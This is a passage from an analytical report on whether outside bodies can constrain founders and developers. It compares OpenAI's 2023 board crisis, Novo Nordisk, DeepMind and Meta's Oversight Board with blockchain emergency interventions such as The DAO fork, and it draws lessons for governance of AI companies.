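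On Monday morning about 500 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported more than 700 signatures by the afternoon, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023) reported 747 of 770 staff, or 97%, by the end of the day. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. The employees wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as Tiku, Verma and De Vynck reported. Some investors were considering a lawsuit.

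The directors still had the legal power to refuse. Altman and Brockman were off the board, so even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three could outvote him. A person with knowledge of the talks told The Irish Times that the directors were ready to find out whether employees would really leave. But on Tuesday 21 November they agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. The share sale went ahead. The old board did get Altman and Brockman to return without board seats, and Altman to accept an investigation into his conduct.

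### What the investigation and the trial added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the old board had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, telling important partners or letting Altman respond. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended, less than four months after losing his seat.

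The directors who commissioned this review released only a summary of it. All of them had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, except D'Angelo, who had helped make that deal. These are reasons to be cautious about the finding that Altman did not have to be removed. The finding that the old board told the truth about its reasons for firing him is easier to believe, because it did not help him.

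Testimony at Musk's trial suggests that trust and safety were harder to separate than the summary implies. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on management keeping the board informed, and that the directors doubted what Altman told them. If directors cannot rely on a chief executive's account of ordinary business, they cannot rely on his account of a safety test either. Altman acknowledged "misunderstandings" but testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," ABC7 News reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

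The Mendocino Voice also reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, said in evidence that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Few people in the dispute denied that the board had this right. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, was more concerned about the outcome than the right itself, because she thought the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced.

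### Could the directors have won?

One explanation for the directors' defeat is that they prepared badly. They dismissed a popular founder with one vague sentence about candour, so employees heard much of the story from his side. McCauley said that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He had also relied on second-hand accounts, without speaking to several of the people his memo named.

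The directors' most damaging mistake may have been to appoint Murati before making sure she supported them. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had helped persuade the directors to act, but that after the dismissal Murati would not tell her own team this. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati told the court that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). On either account, the directors could have found out where she stood before they announced the dismissal.

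But preparation was also risky, because any executive, lawyer or investor the directors consulted could have warned Altman and given him time to organise his supporters or try to change the board. Secrecy allowed the directors to dismiss him, but it also prevented them from building support for the decision.

The other explanation is that no preparation would have been enough, because employees had too much money at stake and could work elsewhere. Suppose an employee expected to lose $1 million if the share sale collapsed, and thought that leaving without another job would cost her $200,000. She would join a revolt if she thought it had more than a 20% chance of success. A guaranteed job at Microsoft might reduce the cost of leaving to $20,000, and she would then join if the chance was above 2%. Researchers could also go to Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match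 the pay of any who resigned from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023).

These numbers are invented, and signing a letter is much easier than changing employer, so nobody knows how many of the 747 would have left. The directors might have refused their demands. Murati wrote in a text message to Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed, understandably. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work for a company over which the nonprofit had no authority.

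If the directors had prepared better, the staff would probably have divided, and the directors could have run a company that had lost a third of its researchers. The staff who signed the letter objected to the process as well as the result, so a fuller explanation might have mattered to some of them. But that would not have saved the share sale or stopped Microsoft from hiring. The directors' mistakes explain why almost all the staff supported Altman, but he might have won with much less support.

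### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, was struggling in 2025. Its share price had fallen, and Mike Doustdar had replaced Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen as chief executive that August. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls most of the shareholders' votes, wanted faster change. Its chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, is a former chief executive of the company. He began attending its board meetings as an observer when Doustdar took over and was due to get a full seat the next year, according to Fortune (2025).

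The company's board offered to add a few people with new skills and keep most of its members. The Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave*. The two sides could not agree, and on 21 October Novo Nordisk announced that its chairman, Helge Lund, its vice chairman and five independent directors would not stand for election at a special shareholders' meeting. Kasim Kutay, who ran the Foundation's investment company, would be the only one of the eight shareholder-elected directors to remain. The four directors elected by employees also stayed.

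The Foundation already had replacements in mind. On 14 November, shareholders elected Sørensen as chairman and three other board members (Novo Nordisk, 2025). A fifth candidate, a former head of research at Pfizer, had withdrawn the evening before for personal reasons, but this did not delay the election. The dispute took 24 days from the announcement to the election of the new board.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Novo Nordisk, 2025 |
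|---|---|---|
| Votes | Four of six directors, one of whom later changed sides | A controlling owner with most of the shareholders' votes |
| Staff | Could move to Microsoft together and continue similar work | Could leave, but not with the company's patents, factories or drug approvals |
| Outside capital | Needed investors' money and Microsoft's computing power | Earned its own money from selling drugs |
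| Public explanation | A vague charge of poor candour | An open disagreement about how fast to renew the board |
| Successors | An interim chief who wanted Altman back, then an outsider with little time to win support | An experienced chairman, and a chief executive already in place |

Public explanation is probably the least important of these differences. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation*, Lund said only that the two sides could not "reach a common understanding" about the pace and extent of change, which is hardly more detailed than OpenAI's statement. But shareholders could already see that the share price had fallen, and the Foundation did not need to persuade them because it had the votes. OpenAI's directors had to persuade employees, who had no vote but could leave.

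The Foundation also had an easier task. It removed directors, who supervise the company, and left Doustdar and his managers in their jobs. Like other investors, it wanted the company to recover commercially. Its success is good evidence that a controlling foundation can replace a board that disagrees with it, but much weaker evidence that a foundation could make managers give up a profitable product for the public's sake.

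The change also left the company with fewer independent directors. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors counted as independent after the meeting, although the company intended to increase the number to at least four. Sørensen remained chairman of the Foundation while chairing the company. Novo Holdings, the Foundation's investment company, said he would hold both posts only for a limited period. Until he gives one up, the person best placed to criticise the company's board on the Foundation's behalf also leads that board.

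### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) describes two of their proposals: a partial spin-out and a legal structure like a nonprofit's. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

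Google had never given up any control here, so it did not have to take any back. DeepMind's leaders could only ask for independence, because they had no shares with special votes, no trust and no enforceable contract. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* reports that Google was also paying for the laboratory's large losses and wanted to earn something from its research. Both articles rely on reporting by Parmy Olson in the Wall Street Journal, so they are not independent accounts of the talks.

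The founders' best chance to obtain an enforceable right was probably before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. Afterwards they could threaten to leave, but they would have had to replace Google's money and computers. OpenAI's staff had an offer from Microsoft that would have provided both.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave some enforceable authority to an outside body, the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual cases, according to the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta may decline them.

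Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so that it cannot withdraw the money after an unwelcome ruling. It has promised at least $35 million a year for three years, through 2027, according to The Daily Wire. After that, Meta can decide whether to pay more, which gives the board's leaders a reason to stay on reasonable terms with it. That reason may have grown stronger since the board's co-chairs became managers of the company that runs the board, where they help set the budget.

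On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta was ending its American fact-checking programme and relaxing its restrictions on contentious subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta's Oversight Board had no power to block the changes. In April it published rulings in 11 cases, the first to take account of the new policies. It criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and departing from the company's regular procedure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*.

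In some of these cases the board let Meta leave up controversial posts, including some about transgender people's access to bathrooms. In others it ordered the company to remove posts containing racist slurs. Meta welcomed the rulings that favoured free expression and did not comment on the orders to remove posts, according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. The board also made 17 recommendations about the wider policies, which Meta had to answer but not adopt.

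The trust seems to have worked, because the board publicly criticised the company that pays for it. But the January changes affected posts across Meta's platforms, and the board can rule on very few of those posts. It issued 53 case decisions in 2024, according to Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*. Obeying such a decision usually requires very little of Meta, which may be why the company was willing to make the decisions binding.

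The Oversight Board's influence through recommendations is harder to measure. Its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that 74% are complete, in progress or, by Meta's account, things the company already does. Meta reports 80% for a slightly earlier total of 292, but includes recommendations whose feasibility it is still assessing. Both figures count a small change to a notice the same as a major change of policy, so a company could have a high rate while rejecting the recommendations it finds most burdensome.

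### When a legal right became practical control

In all four cases, outsiders could achieve no more than their legal rights allowed. DeepMind's leaders had no right to independence, and Meta's Oversight Board had no right to decide general policy, so Google and Meta could refuse them without breaking any rule.

Where the legal right was broad enough, the result depended on whether the people who used it could keep the organisation running afterwards. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had a new chairman ready, and the company's managers and factories carried on as before. OpenAI's directors needed a chief executive the staff would follow, staff who would stay, and partners who would keep supplying money and computing power, but they had secured none of these before they acted.

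Four cases are too few to turn these differences into a list of requirements. OpenAI and Novo Nordisk differed on almost every point in the table, so we cannot tell which difference decided the result. Even if each of the five factors could take only two values, they would form 32 possible combinations, and four cases could cover at most four of them. The industries differ too. A drug company can survive the loss of many researchers for years because patents protect its products, while an AI company may fall behind within months.

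These disputes are also famous, and outside authority may work best when nobody hears about it. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee obtained, for example, became public only through testimony at Musk's trial. A manager who expects a refusal may never make the request, which leaves no record. Even when a dispute occurs, outsiders may struggle to judge the result. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

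Dismissing a founder is also the most demanding use of outside authority, because the directors need a successor and employees have to accept a new leader at once. Employees can accept an order not to release a model much more easily, since they can keep their jobs, their colleagues and their chief executive. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates still decides for the company whether a model is safe enough to release, and the safety committee can then intervene. If the committee did, employees would have less reason to revolt than they had in 2023, unless the delay threatened another share sale.

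## Do crises return decentralized networks to a few decision-makers?

OpenAI and Novo Nordisk had boards, so it was clear who had the right to decide. Many blockchains have no board or chief executive, and their founders often cite this as proof that nobody can take control. An emergency such as a theft tests that claim, because somebody has to decide whether to reverse the theft before the thief spends the money.

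### How people change or stop a blockchain

To reverse a payment, developers first write a new version of the client, the program that participants run to keep their copy of the ledger. Validators or miners then have to install it. Exchanges, where people trade coins for dollars, decide which version of the ledger to recognise. Anyone who objects can keep running the old software and continue the old chain.

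Although this formally gives several groups a veto, few people can write client software, and most participants install what those people publish. *The Impact of Blockchain Governance on Network Scaling* (2026) observes that Ethereum's client teams, core developers and Foundation make most of the network's decisions, and that this group does not grow as more participants join.

Rule changes differ in how much they disrupt a network. A soft fork tightens the rules, for example by refusing payments from a thief's account. Old software still accepts blocks that follow the tighter rules, so a majority of miners can impose the change on everyone. A hard fork allows something the old rules forbid, such as moving coins without their holder's signature. Old software rejects blocks that do this, so the network splits in two unless everyone switches to the new software.

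Some networks can also stop altogether. On Cosmos Hub and Sui, validators with more than two thirds of the voting power must approve new entries. If 100 validators have equal votes, any 34 can halt the network by refusing to take part, but it takes 67 to approve a change in who owns what. Bitcoin has no such threshold, so if some miners stop, the others carry on.

### The theft from The DAO

In April 2016, volunteers launched an investment fund called The DAO on Ethereum, using code from the company Slock.it. Investors exchanged ether, Ethereum's currency, for tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. DuPont (2017), in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, reports that between 10,000 and 20,000 people put in almost 12 million ether, about 14% of all ether in existence. Vitalik Buterin was one of the fund's twelve curators. The fund's terms gave its code priority over any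 other document, so investors had been told that no person could override the program.

Researchers published warnings about the design in May, and in early June programmers identified a type of bug that could let an attacker empty such a fund. Slock.it prepared a fix but had no power to install it. The token holders first had to review the new version for two weeks and vote for it, and miners then had to accept it. Somebody attacked the fund on 17 June, before this process was complete.

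The program sent a departing investor her ether before reducing her balance. The attacker requested another withdrawal before each one finished, so the program kept paying out against the same balance. DuPont puts the amount taken at 3,689,577 ether, about 30% of the fund and 4.5% of all ether. Estimates of its value range from $50 million to $60 million. According to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), all of Ethereum was then worth about $1.5 billion.

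The attacker could not spend the money yet, because the program had moved it into a "child" fund from which nobody could withdraw for about 27 days.

Within hours, a member of the Ethereum Foundation gathered leading developers in a private chat channel. They urged the main exchanges to stop trading ether so the attacker could not sell any. Some exchanges resisted because they feared a panic, but the major ones eventually agreed. A group of friendly hackers used the same bug to move the rest of the fund's ether out of the attacker's reach.

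### The first remedy fails

In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, posted the same day, Buterin (2016) described a proposed soft fork that would freeze the stolen ether. He asked miners to install it if they agreed, and told exchanges they could safely resume trading. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) invited the community to give its view, and miners could vote through a setting in the blocks they produced.

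The soft fork was due to begin on 30 June. Two days earlier, Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog by computer scientists, explained how it would expose the network to attack. Ethereum users pay miners a fee for each step of computation, which makes it expensive to flood the network with useless work. Under the soft fork, miners would have to discard any transaction that touched the stolen ether, and could not charge for it. An attacker could therefore delay ordinary users' payments at no charge by sending miners long calculations that touched the stolen ether only at the end.

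The Foundation's developers accepted the point. In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) told users they could avoid the problem by voting against the soft fork, and noted that nobody could withdraw the ether before 14 July anyway. A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the same weakness would affect any attempt by miners to block transactions based on what those transactions did. Freezing the thief's account was therefore harder than rewriting the ledger to take the money back.

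### The vote and the fork

The remaining option was the hard fork. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote on 15 July that neither the Foundation nor "any other single entity" could make the decision. Wilcke's team, which maintained the widely used Ethereum client Geth, would let an online vote weighted by each voter's ether holdings decide whether Geth would support the fork by default. Wilcke attributed the hurry to a lack of time.

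The count a day later showed that holders of 4.5 million ether, or 5.5% of the total, had voted. Those in favour of the fork held 87% of that ether, or less than 5% of all ether, and about a quarter of the votes in favour came from a single address. This turnout isn't unusual for such votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) finds that in the median organisation run by token holders, 4.3% of tokens take part.

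The vote had no legal force, but it set the software's default, so anyone who simply installed the update joined the fork. Opponents could keep running the old software, but the Foundation advised them to update too and turn on an option that rejected the fork.

Miners also based their decisions on what other miners did. In the mining pool ethpool, 65% of those voting opposed the fork. The pool's operators joined it anyway, because all the other major pools were doing so and they did not want to earn coins on a chain that everyone else had abandoned. As in the two-group example, where each group resisted only if it thought the other probably would, ethpool gave way because it was sure that nobody else would hold out.

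The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork had moved about 12 million ether, including the ether the friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. Roughly 85% of miners were on the new chain, and investors had already recovered about 4.5 million ether.

### Ethereum Classic

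Supporters of the old chain renamed it Ethereum Classic. According to the project, many people expected the chain to disappear within hours. At first no major exchange would trade its coin. CoinJournal's *The Night Poloniex Listed Ethereum Classic* points out that opponents of the fork therefore couldn't express their view through a market price. Then Poloniex, a large exchange, listed the coin, and other exchanges followed.

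An exchange listing matters because miners need to sell the coins they earn. If the old coin is worth a tenth as much as the new one, a miner earns the same on either chain once the old chain has a tenth of the new chain's computing power. A small chain can therefore survive as long as some people will buy its coin.

By September, Ethereum Classic was worth $119 million, making it the sixth-largest cryptocurrency, according to Fortune (2016). Its supporters had published a declaration of independence promising a blockchain free from "third party interference". But the Ethereum Foundation kept the Ethereum name for the new chain, and Buterin announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the Foundation would focus its resources on that chain.

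Ethereum Classic, the smaller chain, was also less secure. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained control of most of its computing power and spent the same coins twice, stealing several million dollars. The chain still runs in 2026, so the people who disagreed had a real alternative, but choosing it meant leaving behind most of the developers, users and computing power that had protected them.

### Who decided?

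*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology* (2025) describes Ethereum's fork as an emergency intervention by a small group of influential people, which miners, exchanges and users then approved by adopting it. *The Impact of Blockchain Governance on Network Scaling* stresses instead that Ethereum split in two. Both descriptions fit, because the small group carried out its plan but could not make everyone follow it.

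Some members of that group had a financial interest in the fork. Fortune reported that influential supporters had invested in The DAO and stood to get their money back. Opponents called the fork a bailout. This interest is a reason to doubt that the group would have acted as quickly for strangers, though it does not make the decision wrong, since thousands of ordinary investors also got their money back.

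*Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018) compares the episode with a state of exception, in which a government suspends ordinary law to deal with an emergency. Many constitutions specify who can declare an emergency and how long it may last. Ethereum had no such rules, so the developers who met in the private channel had in effect declared an emergency themselves.

### Other cases in which a few people acted

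On 15 August 2010, somebody exploited a bug in Bitcoin to create 184 billion bitcoins, on a network designed never to have more than 21 million. Bitcoin's pseudonymous founder, Satoshi Nakamoto, released corrected software within about five hours. Miners who installed it built a new chain without the false coins, and this chain overtook the faulty one in less than a day. Hardly anyone objected, because bitcoins would have been worthless if the false ones had remained valid.

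Bitcoin's ledger split by accident on 11 March 2013, when miners running a new version of the software, 0.8, accepted a large block that version 0.7 rejected. Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* reconstructs the response from public chat logs. One developer, Luke Dashjr, saw that telling miners to downgrade would be quicker than the obvious solution of telling everyone to upgrade, because version 0.8 could accept the old chain but version 0.7 could never accept the new one. Four developers had agreed to the downgrade about 40 minutes after recognising the split.

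About two thirds of the computing power was on the new chain. The operator of one mining pool, BTC Guild, controlled between 20% and 30% of the total and offered to switch to the old chain. Even 20% would raise the old chain's share from 33% to 53%. Once other miners knew that the old chain would win, they had a strong reason to switch too. A few developers also had a cryptographic key that let them send an alert to every user's software, and they used it to tell miners to stop using version 0.8.

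Princeton CITP concludes that centralised decision-making "saved the day" and doubts that thousands of small miners could have coordinated in time. Buterin thought Bitcoin would have survived with some inconvenience if the developers had done nothing. Princeton CITP replies that without their intervention, the split would have lasted for days and exposed merchants to fraud. One merchant did lose $10,000 to a user who wanted to prove that such fraud was possible.

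Steem is a social media blockchain whose coin holders elect its 20 main validators. Its founding company, Steemit, held roughly a fifth of the coins and had said it would use them to develop the network, not to vote. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit. The validators feared he would break that promise, so they froze the company's coins. In early March three exchanges helped Sun replace all 20 validators by voting with their customers' coins. Two of the exchanges later withdrew their votes.

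On 20 March the opponents left and started Hive, a copy of the network that gave everyone except Steemit and some of Sun's supporters their old balance. Steem's new validators later confiscated about $5 million in coins from accounts linked to Sun's opponents, so each side had used emergency powers against the other.

In October 2022, an attacker created about $570 million in new coins on BNB Chain, a network associated with the exchange Binance. The attacker did this by exploiting a bridge, a program that transfers coins between blockchains. The network's staff contacted its 26 active validators one by one, and the validators halted the network for several hours. Before the halt, the attacker had moved more than $100 million to other networks.

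In May 2025, an attacker stole about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on the Sui blockchain. About $60 million of it left the network. Sui had more than 100 validators, and within hours enough of them refused the attacker's transactions to freeze the remaining $160 million. A week later, validators and people who had entrusted coins to them voted, with about 90% in favor, to move the frozen money without the attacker's signature.

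**Liquid, 2026.** In September 2026, somebody withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoins, worth about $320 million, from the Liquid Network, which a federation of companies operates alongside Bitcoin. According to White, in *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network*, the network was halted in response, and its developer, Blockstream, asked exchanges to stop accepting Liquid's version of bitcoin. The people who took the bitcoins left a message claiming to be well-meaning hackers. On 6 September, Blockstream was still trying to contact them.

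White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes how, in 2026, somebody bought $20,200 worth of voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain that its developers had largely stopped working on. The buyer then won a vote that gave them control of two applications holding $9.5 million. After Neutron paused, validators also paused Cosmos Hub, a larger network connected to it, for about 24 hours. The attacker still escaped with $1.8 million. During the pause, the validators moved about 1.73 million of Cosmos Hub's coins from the attacker's account to one controlled by a group of companies that run validators. The attacker had won the vote under Neutron's own rules, so a few companies overrode the result of a formally decentralised procedure, though most people were probably relieved that they did.

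### Cases in which they did not or could not

In May 2017, more than 50 companies agreed to a plan called SegWit2x, which would double the amount of data that fits in a Bitcoin block so that the network could handle more payments. Miners with over 80% of the network's computing power supported the plan. But most of the developers who maintained Bitcoin's main software refused to include the change, and many users said they would keep using the existing version. Traders could already buy contracts on the proposed new coin, which sold for far less than bitcoin. In November, six of the plan's leaders called it off because they had not won enough support.

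**The Parity wallets, 2017.** In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a program on which hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended, freezing about 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million. Few victims were better placed to get a fork than Parity Technologies, which had written the wallets. It also produced one of Ethereum's two main clients, and one of Ethereum's co-founders had helped to found it. A Parity developer proposed a repair in April 2018, but holders of about 55% of the ether in an informal vote opposed it. Parity chose not to release the change alone because that risked another split, so the ether remains frozen.

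In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about 400,000 ether, worth nearly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. Several prominent people in the industry asked whether Ethereum should reverse the theft. Its developers explained that this was impractical because the hackers had quickly begun splitting up the ether and exchanging it, and undoing everything since the theft would have cancelled huge numbers of honest payments. Bybit borrowed enough to cover its customers' losses, so Ethereum did not face thousands of angry investors demanding a fork, as it had in 2016.

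In 2026, attackers stole $387.5 million from another exchange, Bitget. According to White, in *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals*, Circle and Tether, which issue coins tied to the dollar, froze $318,000 of it, less than a tenth of 1%. The attackers had exchanged nearly all the rest for coins that no company can freeze.

### The cases compared

The table counts the people whose agreement mattered most, not everyone who ran the software. The last column shows only whether they later gave up the power they had used.

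| Case | Loss or amount at stake | Key decision-makers | Time taken | Action | Could dissenters leave? | Power later given up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2010 | 184 billion false bitcoins | Nakamoto and large miners | Under a day | Replaced the faulty chain | Yes, but had little reason to | Largely: Nakamoto left the project |
| Bitcoin, 2013 | Risk of a lasting split | Four developers and one pool operator | About an hour | Returned to old software | Yes, but had little reason to | Partly: developers retired the alert system from 2016 |
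| Ethereum, 2016 | $50–60 million | Client teams, large pools and exchanges | 33 days | Moved 12 million ether | Yes, to Ethereum Classic | Not formally, but they have not repeated it |
| SegWit2x, 2017 | No theft | More than 50 companies | Six months | Abandoned the plan | Yes | Never obtained |
| Parity, 2017 | About $150 million | Nobody able to decide alone | Months of debate | None | Yes | Not used |
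| Steem, 2020 | About a fifth of the coins | 20 validators, Sun and three exchanges | About a month | Froze coins, then replaced validators | Yes, to Hive | No |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | About $570 million | 26 validators | Hours | Halted the network | In principle | No |
| Bybit, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Nobody able to decide alone | Days of debate | None by the network | Yes | Not used |
| Sui, 2025 | About $220 million | About 100 validators | Hours to freeze, a week to vote | Froze and moved $160 million | In principle | No |
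| Liquid, 2026 | About $320 million | Blockstream and member companies | Unclear | Halted the network | Unclear | Too early to tell |
| Cosmos Hub, 2026 | $9.5 million exposed, $1.8 million lost | Validators | About 24 hours | Halted, then moved coins | In principle | No sign of it |
| Bitget, 2026 | $387.5 million | Two coin issuers | Unclear | Froze $318,000 | Not relevant | No |

In principle, anyone could copy the ledger, but they would still need validators to run the copy and an exchange to list its coin.

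### What makes intervention more likely

**Few validators.** Small groups acted on Steem, BNB Chain and Liquid, but the size of the group explains little by itself. Sui had about four times as many validators as BNB Chain, and they still acted within hours. SegWit2x failed in 2017 even though it had the support of the few pools that controlled most of Bitcoin's computing power. In the quick interventions, the key people could reach each other easily and wanted the same thing. Princeton CITP makes a similar point about Bitcoin. The 2013 problem had a correct technical answer, and people trusted the developers to find it, while the dispute over block size had no correct answer and was between groups with different interests.

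**Large losses.** In dollars, the Bybit theft was about 25 times as large as the theft from The DAO. As a share of all ether, it was less than a tenth as large. Let L be the share of the currency's value at risk, f the fraction that an intervention could still recover, and D the share of value lost by showing that people can rewrite the ledger. Intervening benefits coin holders as a group if

fL > D.

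The DAO and the Parity wallets both had f close to 1, but L was 4.5% for The DAO and only about 0.5% for Parity. For Bybit, L was about 0.3% and f was small. The formula gives the right answer in all three cases if D was between 0.5% and 4.5%. But nobody has measured D, so it would be easy to choose a value afterward that fits all three cases. Cosmos Hub's validators acted over much smaller sums. They may have thought their users cared less about a permanent ledger, or they may not have considered this at all.

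In a network without a formal authority, a loss may also be easier to reverse when many participants share it. The DAO's losses, which were reversed, fell on thousands of people who had together put in 14% of all ether and who could vote, mine and complain. In the Parity case, a single organisation linked to one of the company's founders had lost more than half of the frozen ether, and it got nothing back. Most accounts of lobbying would predict the opposite, because a few big losers organise easily.

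The 27-day wait gave Ethereum's developers time to try one remedy, discover that it was dangerous and prepare another. Developers usually have far less time to respond to a theft. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* reports that in 60 attacks studied by the security company Blockaid, thieves moved the money in a median of 17 minutes. Only a group that can act without much consultation can respond that fast, which is one reason some networks have set up standing security councils.

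Unlimited time does not help the people who want to act, though. The Parity ether could not be moved, so there was no deadline for a decision, and opponents had months to organise. In 2016 the deadline helped those who wanted to act, because it gave them a reason to hold a vote at one day's notice.

**Separating the stolen funds.** The attacker's ether from The DAO was in a few known accounts, so developers could move it without touching anyone else's money. Validators on Sui and Cosmos Hub were in the same position. The Bybit and Bitget thieves exchanged what they took, and innocent people soon held some of those coins. How easily the stolen funds could be separated fits the response to nearly all the thefts in the table, but it isn't enough by itself, since the ether frozen in the Parity wallets was just as easy to identify and was never released.

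Ethereum's 2016 fork showed that intervention was possible, but it seems to have made later interventions harder. In 2019 Buterin asked his followers how much ether would have to be at stake before they would support another such fork. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* reports that 63% of nearly 14,600 respondents said intervention was never acceptable. The question was hypothetical, but the responses were consistent with the Parity decision the year before. People had seen that a fork could split the community. Ethereum had also grown, and many more businesses relied on its ledger staying the same.

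### Famous cases are not a random sample

A few people intervened in eight of the twelve cases, but two thirds may overstate how often this happens, because a halted network makes news while a theft that nobody tries to reverse is soon forgotten. If writers noticed every intervention but only one in ten of the crises without one, the four cases without an intervention would represent 40 crises, and the true rate would be 8 in 48, or one in six.

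Blockaid's figures suggest that failure is common. In the 60 attacks it counted, victims got back only 0.8% of the $1.18 billion stolen. This figure doesn't measure how often validators tried to help, because an intervention can freeze money without returning it, and a thief may return money after negotiations. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from showing that recovery is rare. But the figure is so low that rescues like Ethereum's must be exceptional.

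Unreported interventions could bias the sample in the other direction, since a small network's developers might persuade a handful of validators to fix a problem without telling anyone. The cases therefore show that control of a formally decentralised network can return to a few decision-makers within hours, but not how often this happens.

### What carries over to AI

In a crisis, power over a blockchain lay mostly with the people who could write a new version quickly and contact the main operators, rather than with those who had votes or ran the software, as users often assumed. Their equivalents at an AI company are the engineers who can change a model and the executives who control the data centres. They need less cooperation than Ethereum's developers did, because thousands of miners had to choose whether to install the fork, while a company can replace a hosted model for all its users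 overnight. A founder who gave users or trustees a vote over the model but kept her engineers and computers could recentralize control more easily than any of the groups in the table.

An informal vote could also let a developer claim that users support her decision. If she asked a million users to approve an emergency change within a day, and most of the 5% who answered said yes, she could announce a large majority in favour. Her position would be even stronger if the change took effect unless users objected.

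Dissenters would find it harder to leave an AI company than a blockchain. When a blockchain splits, everyone who held coins before the split has them on both chains, and a small group can keep the old chain going with modest computing power. Dissenters on Steem could copy its whole history and most users' balances in a few weeks. Users of a hosted model can't copy its weights, and even if the weights were published, they would face the training costs described earlier.

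Published weights are even harder to recover than the coins stolen from Bybit and Bitget. An emergency change like Ethereum's can return stolen coins because a ledger can show only one owner for each coin, but it cannot withdraw a published model, which can have any number of copies.

The motives differ too. Most of the groups in the table were trying to return money to its owners or keep a network running, and many of the people affected were grateful. An AI founder who overruled her trustees in a crisis would be taking back power for herself. Steem is the closest parallel, because a company had promised not to use its votes and its new owner, Sun, then used them. The validators anticipated this and acted first, but they lost control within days because three exchanges sided with Sun. Cloud providers and large investors could likewise decide a dispute at an AI company, and people who objected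 would have no alternative like Hive, the copy of the network that Steem's objectors moved to.

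## Do founders let go in ordinary times? Foundations, token votes and open-source projects

A founder who hands over control on paper but keeps making the decisions has no need to take control back in a crisis. We can therefore test whether a transfer was real by checking who used the transferred powers in quiet periods. Blockchain projects are a good place to start because most of their votes are public.

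### Who holds the votes

Many exchanges, lending services and other projects on Ethereum let holders of governance tokens vote on spending and software changes. These tokens are digital coins that anyone can buy, and each usually carries one vote. Holders can vote directly or assign their votes to a delegate. The projects call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, as did the fund that lost its ether in 2016.

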